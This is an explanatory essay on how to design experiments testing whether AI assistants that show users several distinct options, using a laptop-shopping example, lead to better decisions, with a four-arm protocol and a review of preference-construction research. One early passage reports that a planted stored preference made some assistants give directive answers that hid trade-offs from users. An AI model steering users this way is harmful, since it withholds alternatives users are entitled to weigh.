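# Measuring whether showing alternatives improves outcomes for users of AI assistants

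## What it means to show a user alternatives, and what could count as better

An AI assistant can respond to an open-ended request by giving a single answer, asking for more detail, or showing several different answers and letting the user choose. Designers who favour showing several answers hope that seeing alternatives will help people find out what they care about. Experiments can test whether this happens and whether people are better off as a result. Most of the methods come from older work on consumer choice, medical decisions and recommendation software.

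Suppose a user asks for a laptop "for work, under $1,000". The assistant could recommend one, say a 14-inch laptop at $900 that suits most office work. It could ask a clarifying question, such as what kind of work the user does. Or it could show three laptops chosen to differ: a 13-inch laptop at $950 that weighs 1.1 kilograms, a 16-inch laptop at $850 that weighs 2 kilograms, and a refurbished business laptop at $550 whose memory and battery the owner can replace.

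Showing the three machines is an example of surfacing options, which means showing a user several distinct alternatives, whether or not the user asked for them, before the assistant settles on one. The alternatives need to be distinct because a user would learn very little about what they want from seeing three 14-inch laptops from different brands, all priced within $50 of each other.

Real products mix these replies. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a tool that asks about budget and features, shows products that the user can mark "Not interested" or "More like this", and then writes a buyer's guide that explains the trade-offs. To test whether the options help, an experimenter has to separate their effect from the effects of the questions, the user's feedback and the guide.

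A single recommendation is also a realistic alternative to showing several options, at least for some assistants. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports a test on 20 choice scenarios. An answer counted as "directive" if two judges agreed that it told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. When the assistant's stored notes about the user were neutral, at most 3% of answers were directive. After the researchers planted a stored preference, the share rose to 95% for DeepSeek, 80% for Gemini and 38% for GLM, while two other models stayed at 5% or below. An answer can discuss a trade-off without showing distinct products, so these figures don't measure how often assistants show options. They do suggest that a line of stored text, which the user may have forgotten, can determine whether the user hears of any alternative.

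### Why options might help

People often recognise what they want without being able to describe it. Suppose the laptop user walks to clients' offices every day but left weight out of the request because they had never thought that laptops differ much in weight. Seeing a 1.1-kilogram laptop next to a 2-kilogram one brings weight to mind. Weight was a hidden preference, meaning something that matters to the user's choice but that the user did not or could not state at the start.

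Users who leave out a preference need different help from users who can't yet state one. If the user merely left out weight, a question about weight would have been enough, provided the assistant asked it. A question helps less when the user has no answer yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the draft, and can say only that it needs a "unique tone". The person doesn't know what kind of unique tone when asked. Only after seeing one draft that is too intimate and another that is too distant do they work out that they want something restrained but still revealing.

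Kim and Lee's team turn this into a small formal model. At turn *t*, the user has a set of requirements, *I*(*t*), and there are possible refinements that the user would accept but has not yet thought of. The next set, *I*(*t*+1), adds any of these refinements that the assistant's reply asks about directly or satisfies with something it shows. The user can talk only about what is already in the set, so someone who has thought only of "pet" can't answer "what type of pet?", but a picture of a cat may help them refine the requirement.

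Some evidence suggests that people do get stuck in this way. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of content feeds, and nine described wanting something different without being able to say what. One described opening the search box and staring at it. The interviewees then tried a prototype that offered clickable directions. All 12 clicked an option in the first round instead of typing, though four wanted to type later, once they had narrowed things down. This support is weaker than it looks, because clicking is less work than typing, so a click doesn't show that the option matched anything the person cared about. A bad guess about what to watch next also matters far less than a bad choice of laptop.

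### Does the preference exist before the options appear?

The phrase "hidden preference" suggests that the preference already existed. Standard economic theory assumes roughly that people already have a complete ranking of the possibilities, and that a choice or a well-worded question reveals it. The rival view is that people construct many of their preferences while they are choosing.

The best-known evidence that people construct their preferences comes from preference reversals, which *The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one such experiment in a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair of bets, one gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players first chose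 between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two about equally often, yet 87% of those who had chosen the bet with the higher chance of winning put a higher price on the other one.

Someone with a fixed ranking should give the same order however the question is asked. Later work by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman attributed about 90% of reversals to the change in how people were asked, and only 10% to circular preferences. Most often people overpriced the long shot, plausibly because being asked for a dollar amount draws attention to the dollars on offer.

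Economists tried hard to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts, designed an experiment to address them, and still found reversals. Other experimenters eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that few people face when buying a laptop.

The casino bets had the same average value, so it is not very surprising that the way of asking can change which one people prefer. But Slovic also describes an experiment with cleaner air and a better computer, which no calculation makes equal, and 41% of people chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. An experimenter who asks laptop buyers "which would you take?" may therefore find that they prefer a different machine than if the question were "what would you pay?" That difference could matter to users,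 because preferences constructed by the question would be of little consequence only if the options were nearly equal and either would serve them about as well.

Researchers disagree less about why people construct preferences than about how often they do. In *Constructive consumer choice processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that because consumers have limited processing capacity, they often lack well-defined preferences and build them using strategies that depend on the task. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992) had already reviewed the evidence on judgment and choice from this angle in *Behavioral Decision Research*, and Slovic borrows their description of a decision maker who adapts on the spot and has no "master list" to consult.

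The strongest version of this view would make it hard to test whether options help. If the user had no preference before seeing the three laptops, an experimenter has no earlier preference to judge the choice against. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, take the more workable position that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. The laptop user, for example, has a stable, long-standing dislike of carrying heavy things, and constructed a new preference from it while looking at the three machines: "Under 1.3 kilograms, even if the screen is small." *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Itamar Simonson's case for "inherent" preferences, likewise holds that stable preferences are compatible with construction. If this middle view is right, an experimenter can still ask whether the new preference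 serves the old value.

If people construct their preferences when asked, that also changes what counts as a good measurement. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the preferences are built during the measurement instead of uncovered by it. They ask for a "building code" that depends on the purpose. A shop that wants to predict sales should reproduce the hurried conditions in which people buy, while a researcher who wants to know what is good for the user has reason to slow people down and show them more.

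Recent AI research tends to avoid the issue. Kim and colleagues say that they model discovery, not construction, so the assistant in their simulations can bring out only what the user was already disposed to want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses the word "construct", but in its formal model each user has a target item in mind from the start, and the "right" value of every feature is the value that item has. The user becomes more aware of the target during the conversation, but the target doesn't change. This simplification is sensible for scoring software, but it assumes that the assistant can't have talked the user into something.

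### What a question, an example and an explanation can each bring out

Options are not the right tool for every hidden preference. Saracay and colleagues sort the features of a product into three kinds, with names taken from the economics of information:

- A search feature is one on which the user already has a view, so a question is enough. The laptop's price and, for most people, its screen size belong here.
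- An experience feature is one on which the user needs examples before they know what they like. How much screen to give up for a lighter bag is probably of this kind.
- A credence feature is one on which the user needs an explanation. "Replaceable memory" means nothing to someone who doesn't know that many laptops have memory the owner can't change.

How features are sorted depends on the person, since a technician can answer the memory question at once. Their small human study supports this. A list of options reveals both search and experience features, but it doesn't help users judge a credence feature unless somebody explains it. If the refurbished laptop is labelled only "2 SO-DIMM slots", most users will overlook the fact that might have decided their choice.

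The economists who coined these terms meant something slightly different. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) defines search qualities as those a buyer can determine by inspection before buying, such as the style of a dress, and experience qualities as those the buyer can't determine until afterwards, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Nelson's distinction depends on when the buyer can check a quality, while the one Saracay and colleagues make depends on when the buyer can form a preference about it. The style of a dress is a search quality in Nelson's sense because anyone can look at it, but it is an experience feature in the other sense for a shopper who needs to see several dresses before knowing which cut they like.

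The older meaning is a useful reminder that a list on a screen can't show users everything that will matter to them. A user may care a great deal about a laptop's keyboard feel and fan noise but find this out only after a week of typing, and pictures and specifications won't reveal it sooner.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) credits Michael Darby and Edi Karni with adding credence goods to Nelson's scheme in 1973, and defines them as goods where an expert knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs. Car repair is the usual example. A driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed the expensive repair or would have run just as well after a cheap one. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) note that buyers often can't verify the quality they received even after using it. Similarly, a laptop user who pays $200 for memory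 they never need can't tell that it was unnecessary, and will report being happy with it.

### From seeing options to being better off

Showing users alternatives helps them as designers intend only if five things happen in order, and each can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

1. The user sees the options. Someone who reads the first laptop and stops has in effect received a single recommendation.
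2. A new preference appears. The user now says that weight matters. Researchers can track this with a preference count, the number of separate preferences a user has stated, compared before and after seeing options.
3. The choice changes. If the user would have bought the light laptop anyway, because a colleague owns one, the discovery was real but idle.
4. The result is better. A changed choice can also be a worse one, for instance if the 2-kilogram machine made a middling one look light, and the particular set of options can push people about in other ways too.
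5. The gain exceeds the cost. Reading three descriptions takes time, and if the assistant broke into other work to show them there is also an interruption cost: the time, effort and errors caused by breaking into a task, including the time needed to resume it.

Each of these claims is about a difference, so a study needs a comparison arm, a group of participants who get something other than the options being tested, such as the single answer or the question. A rise in the preference count shows very little about the last two steps, which are the ones the user would care about. Options can also help without creating a new preference, as when the user notices that a perfectly good laptop costs $550, so an unchanged preference count doesn't prove that the options were useless.

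### Four kinds of "better"

Suppose the user has bought a machine. There are at least four things one could measure, and they can point in different directions.

Decision quality concerns whether the user got the laptop that suits them best, not just one that meets the request. OpenAI measures the accuracy of its shopping tool as the percentage of products that meet the user's requirements, such as price and specifications. All four laptops in the example meet "for work, under $1,000", so any reply that names one of them gets a perfect score. To learn which laptop participants prefer, an experimenter can have them inspect every available option after the task (a full-list review), then offer them the chance to change their choice (a switching task). Decision accuracy is the share of participants who keep the choice they made with the tool.

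Accuracy treats a near miss and a disaster alike. The shortfall does not: it is the value to the user of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen. In symbols, if *A* is the set of available laptops, *U* the user's valuation and *c* the laptop they bought,

shortfall = max over *a* in *A* of *U*(*a*) − *U*(*c*).

If, after the review, the user would score the light laptop 90 out of 100 and the 14-inch one 75, then accepting the single recommendation of the 14-inch one leaves a shortfall of 15 points. Decision theorists call this shortfall "regret", which can be confused with the feeling.

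Satisfaction is the user's rating of the laptop or of the conversation that led to it. Felt regret is the user's report of wishing they had chosen differently. Later consistency is whether the choice lasts. Researchers measure it as retest consistency, which is how often a person makes the same choice or states the same preference when asked again.

Suppose two buyers have the same needs. One buys the 14-inch laptop the assistant recommended, with a shortfall of 15, and feels no regret because they never saw another option. The other sees all three options and buys the light laptop, with a shortfall of zero, but sometimes regrets giving up the big screen. If felt regret were the only measure, showing alternatives would look harmful, even though it led the second buyer to the better laptop.

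Consistency can mislead in the same way. If asked again a month later, the first buyer may still choose the 14-inch laptop because it is the only one they know. The second buyer may now want the 16-inch laptop because they have changed jobs and stopped travelling, which makes them inconsistent even though their earlier choice wasn't wrong at the time.

Slovic suggests that working out a strong rationale for a treatment choice might protect a patient from regret. If the same holds for laptops, an assistant that shows three options and explains why the light one is best could make a buyer who would have chosen it anyway feel less regret and more satisfaction, without improving the decision.

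## Choosing what to compare the options with

Whether showing options helps depends on what the user would get instead. If a user asks for a laptop without mentioning weight, showing three that differ in weight will probably work better than recommending a single 14-inch laptop, but it may work no better than asking about weight.

The laptop example also contains a mistake that would ruin a real test. The single recommendation, a 14-inch laptop, was not among the three the assistant showed. If people chose better from the three, that might be because the 13-inch laptop is a better buy for most people, in which case the assistant should have recommended it. To avoid this, the experimenter can use the assistant's top-ranked laptop as the single recommendation and also include it among the three.

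### What each comparison arm isolates

A comparison with the single best answer measures the combined effect of showing several products instead of one. Someone shopping for a laptop, for example, sees more models, learns that laptops vary in weight, and has to choose between them. A company deciding how its assistant should reply would want this comparison first, but couldn't tell from an improvement which of these changes caused it.

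To separate variety from quantity, the experimenter can show another group three laptops that all closely match the request, such as three similar 14-inch machines. This group can also compare laptops and has three chances of seeing one they like. If the people who see distinct laptops still do better, variety is the likely reason. *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists* (Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues, 2011) varied how diverse a list of recommendations was while controlling how attractive the items were overall. Without that control, worse items could cancel out the benefit of variety, because software usually has to go further down its ranking to find varied items. FlatFinder, the student-housing tool in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011), kept the number of options constant, showing six flats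 whether or not some were included to bring out new preferences.

Comparing options with a clarifying question tests whether showing options does more than asking would, but asking can itself change how people review the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 180 people to get help with everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, from an assistant that either answered directly or asked two questions first. Every answer was about 200 words long and arrived after the same wait. Two of each person's three answers broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a smart lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of answers unchanged, against 46% in the other group. They also accepted more of the faulty answers (52% against 39%) and spent less time reviewing (55 seconds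 against 81).

So if showing three laptops works better than asking a question, part of the reason could be that the question made people check less. People may have checked less because the questions made them feel understood, or because their answers let the assistant tailor its response, while the other group got a version picked at random. Zheng and colleagues say their design can't separate these two explanations. Adding a group that answered the questions but still got a randomly picked version would separate them.

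The question also has to be one that people can answer. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, instructing a Llama model to help users discover what they wanted lowered its discovery score on a drawing task from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Almost any set of options would look good compared with such questions. Real people may like questions more. In a preliminary study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), participants mostly picked questions about attributes while their needs were vague, and concrete items once their needs were clearer. But they chose the reply they preferred in scripted scenarios, which is weak evidence about which reply would lead to a better choice.

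Options can be compared with an explanation that gives the same information without the examples. For instance, the assistant recommends one laptop and adds that laptops under $1,000 weigh about 1.1 to 2 kilograms, that the lighter ones tend to have smaller screens, and that some let the owner replace the memory. If people choose as well after reading this as after seeing three laptops, they needed the facts more than the examples. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) has arms of this kind. Its 290 participants all judged whether a theme was present in a text, with no AI, a bare recommendation, a recommendation plus an explanation, a recommendation plus alternative interpretations to explore, or evidence with no recommendation. The explanation also included cues about uncertainty, so a difference between the bare recommendation and the explained one could be due to the explanation or the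 cues.

The experimenter, rather than the participants, has to decide who gets which kind of help. Saracay and colleagues let 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater ask for examples or an explanation whenever they couldn't answer a question. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Because they chose the help themselves, and for different features of the sweater, the gap doesn't show that examples work better.

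The last arm to consider recommends one laptop and adds a button that reveals the others. Comparing it with options that appear automatically isolates the effect of showing them unasked. Xie and Qi ran a similar comparison on 28 people, half of whom had to start the conversation with the AI themselves. For the other 14, the AI spoke first, so all of them took part by design. This group rated the AI's initiative as more acceptable than the first group did (5.6 against 4.2 out of 7) and did not feel significantly less in control, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Options on request will probably do least for the people who most need them, because someone who has never thought about a laptop's weight has no particular reason to press the button.

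### What has to stay equal

The arms should use the same model, catalogue and page layout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends interfaces that are identical except for the feature being tested. If the three laptops come with photographs and the single recommendation is plain text, the photographs may account for some of the difference in outcomes.

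Length is hard to equalise because three descriptions need more words than one. The experimenter either lets the length differ or fills out the single recommendation. If the filler explains how laptops differ, the single recommendation turns into the explanation arm of the experiment. It's safer to add details about the recommended laptop, such as its ports and battery life. The experimenter should allow everyone the same amount of time but record how much they use, because extra reading time is one of the drawbacks of showing options.

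Holding the quality of the laptops equal shows what variety does by itself, but it also removes any advantage that the real assistant would get from finding better ones. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) has a similar limitation. It studied how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. The experimenters chose at random which tasks got no advice, so that the advice was equally accurate in every condition and any effect had to come from people's reactions. According to the paper, a real system might instead withhold its worst advice, which would make the remaining advice more accurate on average.

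Comparing two whole systems gives up most of these controls. *ChoiceMates*, for instance, compared a new multi-agent tool with web search and with a custom version of ChatGPT. In a user study by Kim and colleagues, 75 people wrote with a base model, the same model with a prompt about helping users discover their intent, or a version trained for that purpose. The first two differ only in the prompt, but the trained version may also write better stories, which would affect its ratings. That may not matter to someone choosing between finished products, but a designer can't learn from such a comparison whether to add options to an existing assistant.

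### Randomising people or requests

An experimenter can assign each person to one arm for the whole study, or assign each request separately, so that the same user sometimes sees three laptops and sometimes one. Assigning by request lets the experimenter compare each person with themselves, which removes much of the noise caused by large differences between people. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) did this for software agents. It randomly assigned a variant to each new conversation and kept that variant if the user returned to the conversation.

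However, people can change which tasks they submit when each task is randomly assigned. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, asked 57 software developers to submit their tasks and then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Randomly assigning developers instead of tasks would reduce this problem, but METR expects it to worsen selection in which developers take part and to make effects harder to detect. A study of a shopping assistant could have the same problem if users noticed that they got options only half the time and made their important purchases elsewhere.

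The bigger problem for a test of options is that people learn from them. Once the laptop user has seen a 1.1-kilogram machine, they will ask about weight the next time, even if that request is in the single-answer condition, which makes that condition look better than it should. Giving people a different product each time helps, but they may still have learned to ask which features they've overlooked.

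*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports no carry-over in tests of Airbnb's search, including ones that randomise each search. But the check was for effects left over from an earlier experiment, so it doesn't rule out carry-over from one search to the next, such as when a guest realises during one search that they want a kitchen and still wants one in the next.

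### How reversing the order exposes the leak

In a crossover, everyone uses both versions, and half the participants use them in the opposite order. Let *b* be decision accuracy with a single answer in the first round, *e* the effect of showing options, *p* the improvement from doing the task a second time, and *c* what people carry over from having seen options earlier. If a single answer leaves nothing behind and *e* is the same in both rounds, the expected accuracy is:

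| Order | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, then options | *b* | *b* + *p* + *e* |
| Options, then single answer | *b* + *e* | *b* + *p* + *c* |

In the first group, accuracy with options exceeds accuracy without them by *e* + *p*. In the second group, the difference is *e* − *p* − *c*. Averaging the two cancels the practice effect *p* and leaves *e* − *c*/2. If people keep the full benefit of the options after they are removed, *c* equals *e*, and the crossover estimate is only half of the true effect *e*. Comparing the groups in the first round alone still gives *e*, because nobody has seen the other version yet.

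FlatFinder shows how the effect of suggestions can carry over between rounds. Accuracy rose from 45% to 80% when suggestions were added in the second round, but fell only from 72% to 67% when they were removed. The average within-person difference was therefore 20 percentage points, compared with a difference of 27 between the groups in the first round. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* attributes the small drop to people remembering the preferences they had discovered. They may also have remembered the flat they chose, since both rounds used the same listings and they were told to name a new choice only if it was better. With only 40 students in total, the study can't give a precise estimate of the carryover.

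Medical researchers deal with carry-over by leaving a washout period between treatments so the first drug can wear off. But *The Use and Reporting of the Cross-Over Study Design in Clinical Trials* found no mention of washout in 55% of 218 trials. In a study of preferences about prioritising COVID-19 patients, *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) put "memory-cleansing" questions between two methods of choosing what to ask, and reversed the order of the methods for half the participants. Such questions may blur someone's memory of their last few answers, but they won't erase what the person has learned, such as that laptops differ in weight. Assigning each person to one arm is better, though it takes more participants.

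### Counting everyone, including those who ignored the options

Leaving out people in the options arm who never click on an option undoes the randomisation, even if the options can hardly have helped them. Suppose options have no effect, and 40% of people in each arm are careful shoppers who choose accurately 80% of the time, while the rest do so 50% of the time. Accuracy is then 62% in both arms. If only the careful shoppers click, comparing clickers with the whole single-answer arm gives 80% against 62%, a false benefit of 18 points.

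The remedy is to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. McCoy (2017), in *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials*, explains that this preserves the benefits of randomisation. It also answers the practical question of whether showing people options helps, since an assistant can't make them look. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends stating how many people in each group were assigned, treated and analysed.

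This doesn't solve the problem of people who leave before the experimenter can measure anything. In the trials reported in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), 30.7% of participants did not complete the final test, and the share differed modestly between arms. If people who dislike comparing laptops quit when they see three, the results from those who stay will make showing options look more helpful than it is.

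One check is whether the result holds under an assumption that works against it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) applies this check to an experiment in which 85 people remained in the AI arm and 83 in the control arm. Dropping the two lowest scorers from the AI arm made the groups equal in size and should have made AI look less harmful, but the decline in performance remained. This is reassuring when the arms differ by two people, but no such check is likely to make the result credible if a third of the sample is missing.

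Novelty can also distort the results. A person who is used to single answers may study three laptops unusually carefully the first time and skim them by the fifth. A single session measures only the careful reading, so the experimenter should let people get used to the format first or follow them over several purchases.

With enough outcomes, some comparison will look good by chance. If showing options had no effect, a study with five independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold would still have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Comparing the options with three other arms on each outcome takes 15 tests, which would raise that chance to 54% if the tests were also independent. Real effects may also point in different directions. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, questions raised both satisfaction and acceptance of faulty answers, so a team free to pick its outcome afterwards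 could have called them a success or a failure. Choosing one primary outcome in advance, and publishing the choice, prevents this. The other outcomes are still worth reporting as secondary results.

### A four-arm protocol for the laptop assistant

The design below leaves out the explanation and on-request arms, because each extra arm needs more participants. They would make a sensible second study.

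| Arm | What the assistant shows | What comparing it with "Distinct" measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single | The top-ranked laptop | The whole effect of showing distinct options |
| Question | One question, then the laptop that ranks first given the answer | Whether options do more than asking |
| Similar | The top-ranked laptop and two close matches | The effect of variety, with quantity equal |
| Distinct | The top-ranked laptop and two that differ from it in weight, screen size or ease of repair | |

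1. Recruit people who plan to buy a laptop for under $1,000 within three months. Ask each to write their own request, list what matters to them, and say how much they know about laptops.
2. Before assigning anyone, rank a fixed catalogue of 40 laptops for each request. Pick the two close matches and the two distinct alternatives so that the ranking program rates both pairs as about equally suitable.
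3. Have the same model write the clarifying question from the request alone. An experimenter who knows that weight will matter could otherwise write an unrealistically good question. Accept "I don't know" as an answer.
4. Randomise each person once, to one arm, separately for those who know a lot about laptops and those who don't.
5. Use one model version and one page layout throughout. Keep replies to about 200 words and allow everyone ten minutes, recording the time they use.
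6. Give everyone a practice round in their own arm with an unrelated product, such as a desk lamp, so that the format is no longer new.
7. Let people choose any laptop in the catalogue, including ones the assistant didn't show. If the Single arm could choose only the recommended laptop, its accuracy would depend entirely on the assistant's guess.
8. Run the same full-list review and switching task in every arm. Give one participant in 50 the laptop they end up with, so that the choice matters.
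9. Register decision accuracy as the primary outcome and Distinct against Single as the primary comparison, and set the sample size for that comparison. List shortfall, preference count, satisfaction, felt regret and time as secondary outcomes.
10. Analyse everyone in their assigned arm and report how many left each one. Then repeat the primary analysis on the harshest assumption, that everyone who left Distinct chose badly and everyone who left Single chose well.

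If Distinct beats Single but does no better than Similar, having several laptops to compare was probably enough, and the assistant doesn't need to seek variety. If Question does as well as Distinct, asking may be the simpler way to help. Either conclusion needs an estimate precise enough to rule out a difference that users would care about, since a small study can easily miss a real difference between two arms.

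## Testing whether options bring out preferences users could not state

An experimenter can compare what people say they want in a laptop before and after they see the options, to test whether the options brought out preferences they could not state at first. The experimenter can do this before asking whether anyone chose a better laptop.

1. Ask everyone to write down all that matters to them in a laptop before they see any. The request should not mention weight, screens or any other feature.
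2. Randomly assign people to two groups. One sees the three distinct laptops. The other, the comparison arm, sees none.
3. Ask both groups, in the same words, to go back to their lists and add, change or remove anything they like.
4. Have coders who don't know who saw the laptops count the separate preferences on each list.

For each person, the increase in the preference count is

increase = preferences on the final list − preferences on the first list.

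The effect of the options is the average increase in the group that saw them minus the average increase in the group that only got the second request. Suppose both groups start with an average of 4.0 preferences, and those who saw the laptops end with 6.5 while the others end with 5.2. The first group added 2.5 preferences per person and the second added 1.2 without seeing any laptops, so the options account for 1.3 new preferences per person.

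The increase can hide a change of mind. Someone who deletes "big screen" and adds "under 1.3 kilograms" has an increase of zero, even though they learned a lot from the laptops, so it's better to also report additions and removals separately.

### How much people add when someone simply asks again

People asked to list their objectives leave out many that matter to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list their objectives for a real decision and then tick every relevant item on a master list of about 30. In all three studies, students had missed roughly half of the objectives they ticked. In one study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but on average they still listed only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked.

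The wording of a second request strongly affects how many omitted objectives it recovers. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average and were then randomly assigned to one of six follow-up requests.

| Follow-up request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
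| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Research shows that people usually miss more than half; add any more | 2.77 |
| The same warning; add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same warning; add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same warning; add at least nine | 4.87 |
| The same warning, with four categories to think about | 3.56 |

With the mild request, only 20% of students added any objectives. The warning alone raised that to 88%, and these students rated their new objectives about as important as their original ones.

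How effective options appear depends on the request they are compared with. The laptop group in the example added 2.5 preferences, far more than the 0.55 added after a mild request but slightly fewer than the 2.77 added after a warning. The last two figures come from internship decisions, so they don't carry over directly to laptops. Still, a comparison group that gets only the mild request sets too low a standard. Both groups should get the warning, since an assistant could give it to users with very little effort.

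Recent work on AI-generated software shows the same problem. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at ready-made interfaces, such as a budget planner, and said what they would keep or change. They made 332 requests for changes. In a separate study, 12 people used a tool that marked parts of an interface with questions or alternative designs. Participants said that 63% of the 169 preferences they rated had come from seeing the mark and the rest had already been on their minds. That is decent evidence that the marks made people think of new things. But the study had no comparison condition in which people saw unmarked interfaces and were simply asked to reflect, and the 332 requests from the first study suggest that asking alone can bring out many preferences.

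### Why a higher count can mean little

Counting preferences gives "I'd like it in blue" the same weight as "I can't carry more than 1.3 kilograms". Researchers can address this by asking people to rate the importance of each preference some days later, when they are less likely to remember which ones they thought of themselves. In the internship study that gave students a week to think, Bond and colleagues also included an objective that no student had mentioned, to detect people who rate everything highly. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated that objective 2.9, the objectives they had missed 6.8 and the ones they had listed themselves 7.4. The low rating for the added objective shows that students weren't just rating everything highly, so the objectives they had missed did matter to them.

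Users may state preferences they don't really hold out of politeness, especially after seeing options, because someone who has just looked at three laptops may feel they should have noticed something. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that users sometimes answered questions about their feeds even when they had no strong feelings, and suggests letting people mark a preference as tentative or "not sure". An experimenter can do the same and count only firm preferences.

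Labels can also prompt preferences that the experimenter attributes to seeing the laptops. If the three laptops appear in a table with a row headed "Weight", a participant may write "weight" because they read the word. Coders can count a preference only if it includes a direction or a limit, such as "light" or "under 1.3 kilograms". A more thorough solution is to add a group that sees the row headings without any laptops. If that group adds as many preferences as the group that sees the laptops, the assistant could show a checklist instead.

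Prompts of this kind do not always help, though. In another experiment, Bond and colleagues gave some students four sample objectives for choosing an MBA programme, such as the school's reputation. After the count was adjusted for the four samples, these students did not list significantly more objectives than students who got none. They also missed more of the objectives they later ticked on the master list (10.8 against 7.9). The samples may have kept their attention on similar ideas. Showing a user three laptops that differ mainly in weight might likewise make them less likely to think of fan noise.

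### The CoPref model and its sweater study

CoPref, the model by Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin that sorts features into search, experience and credence features, formally defines the preference count. Let *F* be the set of all features that matter for the product, and let *S*(*t*) be the features on which the user has formed a preference by turn *t*. Most earlier simulations assume an expert user, who can answer any question because *S*(*t*) equals *F* from the start. In CoPref, *S*(1) is small, and a feature joins the set only if the assistant's message suits that kind of feature. Asking "how heavy can it be?" adds weight to *S*(*t*) if weight is a search feature for the user, but not if it is an experience feature. An explanation can add either a search feature or a credence feature.

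At the end, the user judges the recommended products only on the features in the final set. The preference count increases by the size of that set minus the size of *S*(1). This increase can't be negative, because the model assumes that one suitable message is enough and that users never forget or revise a preference. CoShop, a benchmark for shopping assistants, uses the same model for its simulated shoppers.

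Saracay and colleagues ran their sweater study to check the model's assumptions. They recruited the 25 participants by word of mouth. Most were probably under 30, and seven said they were very familiar with sweaters. Each participant filled in an online form with questions about ten features in turn: price, gender, intended style, belt or tie, shoulder style, collar, placement of graphics, material, colour and neckline. For each feature, participants could answer in their own words, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for examples or an explanation saw them and then answered the same question again.

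Every participant asked for help at least once. Eleven of the 25 asked for examples on some features and explanations on others, while the other 14 used only one kind of help. Gender was the only feature that all participants treated the same way. Requests for explanations clustered on a few technical features, such as shoulder style.

The study supports the claim that people differ in which features they need help with. After saying "I'm not sure", participants stated a preference in 85% of cases when given examples and 75% when given explanations. The study is much weaker evidence that the help produced these preferences, because it never repeated the question without help. Some participants might have answered anyway, since a second request signals that the experimenter wants an answer. Repeating the question without help for a randomly chosen half of the unsure participants would show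 how often this happens. If 50% of that group stated a preference, examples would account for only 35 of the 85 percentage points.

Any non-empty answer also counted as a preference, so "crew neck, I guess" scored the same as a firm refusal to wear wool. Participants could still say they didn't care about a feature, such as the neckline, after seeing the help, but this counted as a failure, even though the same answer at the start counted as a settled preference. Finding out that a feature doesn't matter is useful to a shopper, so the 85% may be too low in this respect.

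The participants also didn't buy any sweaters. They could ask for merino wool without paying for it or finding out whether it itched, so we can't tell from their answers whether the new preferences would have influenced a purchase.

### Predicting choices the user has not yet made

A preference that matters should help predict what the person will choose next. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* to compare ways to find out what people want. They assigned 388 people to one of six methods in one of three areas: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some people wrote a description of their preferences, some labelled existing articles, and others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions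 or invented test cases, such as an article about fusion cuisine.

Everyone then judged a new set of cases. GPT-4 used what each person had written earlier to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each case. The score compared the probability it gave to the person's actual answer with the probability it gave without any information about them. In most comparisons, GPT-4's questions and invented cases led to better predictions than people's own descriptions, though the sample was too small to establish this in the bread-stealing task.

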